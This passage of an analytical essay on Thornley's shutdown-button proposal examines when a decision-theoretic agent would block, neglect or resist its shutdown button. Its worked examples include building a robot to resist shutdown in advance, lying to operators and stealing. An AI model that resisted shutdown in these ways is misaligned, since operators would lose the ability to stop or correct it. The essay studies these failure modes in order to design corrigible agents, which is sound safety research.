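| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good lotteries makes no difference | Yes, but only because a linear order has no ties |
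| Backward induction | The agent predicts its own later choices to work out what each action leads to | Not necessarily |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Histories that differ only in what the agent did to the button are equally good | Only if such histories count as the same option |

The selector meets the first two premises because its picks from all menus follow a single linear order. The last premise and the one about shifting probability let us treat the three actions as giving different chances of the same U and P, and backward induction determines what U and P are. Preventing gives the highest chance of U, so by monotonicity an agent that prefers U to P ranks it first.

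Without monotonicity, a consistent agent may leave the button alone even though it prefers to keep running. Suppose the translating agent gets l1 with probability 90 percent if it chooses Prevent, 50 percent if it chooses Leave and 10 percent if it chooses Press, and otherwise gets s1. A designer could list the options in the order l1, Leave, Prevent, Press, s1. The agent would then choose the long trajectory l1 over the short trajectory s1 if both were certain, but it would choose Leave over Prevent.

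An agent could prefer one trajectory to another and still pass up chances to make the preferred one more likely, even when taking them has no downside. This wouldn't be a good way to make an agent safe, because the habit works against the agent's own preferences and training for competence would probably remove it. But because such an agent is possible, a hidden completion of an agent's preferences over trajectories leads it to interfere with shutdown only if it also handles probabilities in the usual way.

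Thorstad accepts monotonicity for the sake of argument but objects to how the theorem describes the situation. If operators ask the agent to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on will end badly, so the agent may come to prefer P. An agent that cares about what people want also won't be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, even if everything else turns out the same, which contradicts the last premise. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to be averse to manipulating their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that agents would need this training only if they were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

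### Paying to block the button

In the theorem, interfering costs the agent nothing. Thornley expects that it will nearly always cost some time, energy or computation, and gives an example in which it does. We can adapt the example to the translating agent, counting each document as one unit of utility:

- **Leave:** The agent translates one document in the morning. It shuts down at noon with probability 0.9. Otherwise it runs until six and translates two more.
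- **Block:** The agent spends the morning on the button and translates nothing. It shuts down at noon with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs until six and translates two documents.

Leave gives an expected total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 documents, and Block gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximizes the expected total therefore blocks its button.

If the agent shuts down at noon, Leave gives one document and Block gives none. If it shuts down at six, Leave gives three and Block gives two. Leave is better conditional on each shutdown time, so it timestep-dominates Block. In general, one lottery timestep-dominates another if both assign positive probability to the same shutdown times, the first is at least as good conditional on each of those times, and it is better conditional on at least one.

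If the agent strictly prefers every lottery to those it timestep-dominates, a selector never picks Block when Leave is available, however it chooses between undominated lotteries. Timestep dominance is transitive, so it has linear completions, and all of them rank Leave above Block. So even an agent whose completion ranks every certain long trajectory above every certain short one won't give up a document to make a long trajectory more likely.

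That combination is hard to defend as rational because it resembles the reasoning of Thorstad's tax-dodger. Thornley discusses a similar case, about paying someone to protect a parked car. He answers that such reasoning fails there because the owner prefers paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas Thornley's agents have no such preference between trajectories of different lengths. But an agent whose selector always takes the longer trajectory acts as if it had such a preference, so his answer is less convincing for that agent.

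### Why an agent might respect timestep dominance

Thornley wants to avoid training agents directly to respect timestep dominance. He argues that competent agents with no preference between shutdown times will respect it anyway, because they won't give anything up to change the chances of outcomes they have no preference between.

In his example, an ice cream shop gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. On Mondays, customers can either name a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays they must spin it. It would be odd for a customer who was happy to spin on Monday to pay the dollar on Tuesday.

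This argument doesn't apply to a customer who always names pistachio. They never spin on Mondays, so there is nothing odd about paying on Tuesdays. Similarly, an agent with a selector always makes the same choice between two certain trajectories, so by Thornley's behavioural definition it has a preference between them. So a designer who gives an agent a fixed tie-break order can't assume that it will respect timestep dominance, and should include timestep dominance among the strict preferences that the selector has to follow.

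The condition that both lotteries allow the same shutdown times is also important. If we dropped it and compared lotteries only at the times they share, we could get a cycle:

- A: the agent shuts down at noon with three documents.
- B: it shuts down at noon with two or at six with five.
- C: it shuts down at six with three.
- D: it shuts down at noon with five or at six with two.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B given shutdown at noon, B to C and C to D given shutdown at six, and D to A given shutdown at noon. These preferences form a cycle, so no linear order can keep all four. Thornley uses a longer cycle of this kind to prove that, under some further conditions, agents that satisfy POST have no preference between lotteries whose shutdown times only partly overlap.

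He argues that the restriction does little harm, since a competent agent won't give any shutdown time a probability of exactly zero. If it did, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept absurd bets against shutdown at that time. So resisting shutdown might leave a 1 percent chance of shutting down at the first opportunity, while allowing it might give a 99 percent chance, and timestep dominance can apply to that choice.

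### Could earlier choices overturn the ranking?

Trammelling could still seem to be a problem, because after a series of trades the agent might act as if it preferred two documents by six to one document by noon. These are the most likely results of Block and Leave, respectively, so the agent might start blocking the button.

Thornley has answered that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences. The agent already prefers Leave to Block, so there is no gap to fill. Any linear completion keeps this preference, since a completion has to keep every strict preference.

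Thornley has also argued that the agent would be unlikely to acquire the troublesome preference. To do so, it would first have to choose between the two trajectories as certainties, giving zero probability to outcomes such as three documents by six. It would later have to give that outcome a positive probability when it considered Leave. But an agent that updates by conditioning on evidence never raises a probability from zero. He described this as new thinking and said he wasn't yet confident in it.

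The first argument is the stronger one, but it assumes that the agent keeps timestep dominance while completing its preferences. The agent could instead assign a utility to each trajectory and maximize expected utility. If it valued the long trajectory one unit above the short one, it would give up anything less than 0.8 units to raise the probability of the long one from 10 to 90 percent. These new preferences wouldn't be a completion of its original ones, because they rank some dominated lotteries above the lotteries that dominate them. But a learning process that rewarded the agent for total output could still move it toward them.

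### When interfering is free

Suppose now that the agent can block the button without losing its morning document. This option, Free Block, gives one document by noon with probability 0.1 and three by six with probability 0.9. Conditional on either shutdown time, it is exactly as good as Leave, so neither option dominates the other.

The completion then determines the choice. If the agent breaks the tie by expected total, it compares 2.8 documents with 1.2 and blocks the button every time. If it breaks ties in favour of early shutdown, it leaves the button alone here, but presses it whenever it can do so without giving anything up. An agent that tosses a coin blocks the button half the time.

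Leave and Free Block are tied, rather than separated by a preferential gap, because they timestep-dominate the same lotteries and the same lotteries timestep-dominate them. If blocking makes the agent even slightly worse off at one shutdown time and no better off at the other, Leave timestep-dominates it, which breaks the tie. Thornley therefore suggests that people make resisting shutdown worse for agents, for example by refusing to trade with those that resist. Training agents to dislike resisting would also help, even if the aversion were weak and patchy.

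One participant in the online discussion of Thornley's proposal doubted that an agent always has to give something up to interfere with shutdown. The agent may have idle computing capacity that it can't use for anything else. Lying to its operators may take fewer resources than collecting accurate data for them. If the shutdown button needs maintenance, letting it fail may take less effort than maintaining it.

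The last example reverses Leave and Block. If the agent spends its morning repairing the button, it will have translated nothing if it shuts down at noon and two documents if it runs until six, and it will probably shut down at noon. If it neglects the button, it will have translated one document by noon and three by six, and it will probably keep running. Neglect dominates repair, so every selector that respects timestep dominance lets the button fail. As Thorstad recounts, Nate Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for agents that tend to repair such safety measures. Thornley's version of the problem requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise be competent.

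An agent can also block its shutdown button by accident. Thornley imagines one that cares only about paperclips and builds a factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only button. He suggests giving agents several ways to be shut down, so that they are very unlikely to block all of them by chance.

### When interfering pays

Interference can also be better at one shutdown time and no worse at any other. Soares and colleagues called this problem "managing the news", and Thornley acknowledges that his agents also have it.

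Suppose the agent translates two documents in the morning, and a coin toss decides whether there is work in the afternoon. On heads, there is none, and the agent runs until six. On tails, three more documents arrive, but there is an 80 percent chance that the operators shut the agent down at noon. Overall, there is a 50 percent chance that it runs until six with two documents translated, a 40 percent chance that it stops at noon with two, and a 10 percent chance that it runs until six with five.

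Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands on tails. This changes the last two probabilities to 10 and 40 percent. If the agent shuts down at noon, it has two documents with or without the robot. If it shuts down at six, it has 2.5 on average without the robot and about 3.3 with it, because the robot makes it more likely that a long run is one with work to do. Building the robot therefore timestep-dominates not building it.

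After the toss, the agent no longer wants the robot. Once it has seen tails, it knows it will have five documents if it runs until six and two if it stops at noon. Giving up any documents to resist would lower those numbers. The danger arises only when the agent can bind itself or another machine in advance.

If the agent has to give up documents for the robot in the morning, the robot no longer dominates, however little the agent gives up, because the agent is worse off if it shuts down at noon. But if the agent gives them up only in the afternoon, the robot still dominates as long as it takes less than about 0.83 documents. This supports another concern of the same participant, that an agent working on a long-term plan could take over its button without losing anything until after the first time anyone could shut it down. So making the agent lose something by interfering may not be enough,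 because the timing of the loss also matters.

Another difficulty is that an agent that resists and is still running at six may conclude that it is powerful and can translate more documents. In Thornley's example, resisting with many resources gives nothing by noon with probability 0.1 and ten documents by six with probability 0.9. Leave still gives one by noon and three by six, so neither option dominates.

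He thinks an agent would then prefer to resist with few resources, since surviving with little effort is even stronger evidence of power. The agent might have a 0.8999 probability of nothing by noon and a 0.1001 probability of eleven documents by six. This option dominates resisting with many resources, but raises the chance of running until six by only 0.01 percentage points compared with Leave.

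Here, a selector that breaks ties by expected total makes the agent resist shutdown when an operator removes a milder form of resistance that it wouldn't have used. The expected totals are 9 for resisting with many resources, 1.2 for Leave and about 1.1 for resisting with few resources. This is the failing triple from priority lists, because few resources dominates many resources, and Leave is between them on the list and unranked against both. If all three options are available, the agent discards many resources and leaves the button alone, since Leave has a higher total than few resources. If resisting with few resources isn't available, the agent resists with many and gets a 90 percent chance of running until six.

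### Leaving the button alone by default

A designer can break ties by putting every option that leaves the button alone ahead of every option that interferes with it. The agent then always picks Leave over Free Block, so in this case a fixed rule is safer than a coin toss.

The rule can be consistent if no option that interferes with the button dominates one that leaves it alone. The designer can then order the options within each group by a completion of timestep dominance, and the whole list agrees with the agent's preferences. But if building the robot or neglecting the button dominates the alternatives, the agent discards the safer option before consulting the list. The list may then also contain a failing triple.

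A rule that excluded interference even when interfering dominates would avoid this, but it would sometimes pick a dominated option and so would no longer be a selector. It would amount to an aversion to interfering, which Thornley treats as a separate safeguard that may fail.

Either way, the designer needs to define interference, which POST was meant to make unnecessary.

If an agent keeps things as they are whenever it has no preference, it will stop an operator from pressing the shutdown button when doing so has no downside for the agent. This is because the current state includes a running agent and an unpressed button. The default therefore has to be an action, such as doing nothing to the button, rather than a state. Even that default can fail if a program the agent started earlier is already guarding the button, since doing nothing leaves that program running.

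Another suggestion in the online discussion was that the agent should prefer the button to be in whatever state it thinks people want. Wentworth replied that the agent could satisfy this preference by changing what people want, and that a wrong estimate of their wishes would be very bad. The proposer answered that whether someone wants to press a button is much easier to learn than human values in general, and that the agent could lean towards believing that they do. Thornley objected that an agent needs other preferences to be useful, and that these may give it reasons to prevent shutdown that outweigh its preference about the button.

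### Ignoring how likely each shutdown time is

Timestep dominance leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later. Taking the $1 is better if the agent is shut down early, and waiting is better otherwise. Thornley proposes settling such choices with a ranking he calls Neutrality+. The agent calculates each lottery's expected utility given each shutdown time, adds up the results, and picks the lottery with the highest sum. It ignores how likely each shutdown time is.

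The principle applies to two lotteries only if they give positive probability to the same finite set of shutdown times. Among lotteries with a single shutdown time, the agent's preferences must satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that utilities are well defined for that time. The designer must also fix an exchange rate between shutdown times. For example, they can train the agent to be indifferent between these two lotteries:

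- an even chance of $1 and an early shutdown, or $0 and a late one;
- an even chance of $0 and an early shutdown, or $1 and a late one.

An extra dollar then counts the same whichever time the agent shuts down.

Thornley derives the ranking from timestep dominance, transitivity, and a weak independence condition about replacing parts of a lottery with equally good ones. For example, the investment is worth 0 after an early shutdown and 3 after a late one, written (0, 3), and the immediate dollar is worth (1, 1). Investing dominates (0, 2.5). Given the exchange rate, the agent is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.3), which dominates (1, 1). By transitivity, the agent prefers to invest.

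The table applies the ranking to the translating agent's options, with a document counting the same at either time.

| Option | Documents if shut down at noon | Documents if shut down at six | Probability of running until six | Expected total | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Free Block | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4 |
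| Resist with many resources | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 0 | 11 | 0.1001 | 1.1 | 11 |

Leave beats Block 4 to 2, and would beat it at any exchange rate, because it is better at both shutdown times. Leave and Free Block tie, so the agent still needs a rule such as leaving the button alone by default. If surviving is evidence of power, the agent chooses the feeble form of resistance. In the robot example, the sum is 4.5 without the robot and about 5.3 with it. If the agent must give up c documents in the morning to build the robot, it loses c at both shutdown times, so it builds the robot only if c is less than about 0.42.

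Neutrality+ ranks all lotteries with the same possible shutdown times completely, though it allows ties. If Thornley is right that a competent agent only faces such lotteries once it is deployed, the agent will have complete preferences over everything it can choose. He says its preferential gaps still matter indirectly, because training it on choices between different lengths leads it to ignore shutdown probabilities later. A complete ranking is therefore compatible with leaving the button alone whenever interfering would lead to a worse outcome for the agent at every shutdown time.

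The axiom that the ranking gives up is Independence, which requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same if we mix a third lottery into both in the same proportion. Suppose the agent can choose between X and Y:

- X: one document by noon with probability 0.8, or six documents by six o'clock with probability 0.2.
- Y: one document by noon with probability 0.2, or five documents by six o'clock with probability 0.8.

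X is as good as Y at noon and better at six, so the agent prefers X. Suppose that a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets the lottery it chose or runs until six with just one document. With the coin toss, if the agent shuts down at six, it has about 1.8 documents on average with X and about 2.8 with Y, so it prefers Y. This reversal follows from timestep dominance alone, so no completion of timestep dominance can satisfy Independence. The reversal also explains why the agent wants a robot before the coin toss and not afterwards.

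An agent that violates Independence may be open to money pumps, and might change its own preferences to avoid them. If it came to prefer Y to X, it would resist shutdown in some cases. Thornley thinks that changing its preferences would be difficult and take a lot of resources. He expects the agent to use the method that takes the fewest resources, which would probably be easy for people to notice.

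The ranking can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn $100 more if it isn't shut down early. The probability of an early shutdown is 1 percent if it works and 99 percent if it steals. Stealing earns a dollar more than working whether or not the agent is shut down early, so stealing timestep-dominates working. An agent whose selection rule respects timestep dominance therefore steals, even though the expected total is about $100 for working and $3 for stealing. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

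The agent need not be as reckless about accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so being hit by a car or running out of battery doesn't count. In his example, a trash-collecting robot can cross a busy road now or wait. Crossing now gives it an even chance of earning 4 units of utility or being destroyed and earning nothing, while waiting earns it 3 for certain. The shutdown signal comes at the same time in each case, so the robot compares expected utilities of 2 and 3, and waits. A delivery robot could make a detour to charge its battery for the same reason, if its designers don't count a flat battery as shutdown.
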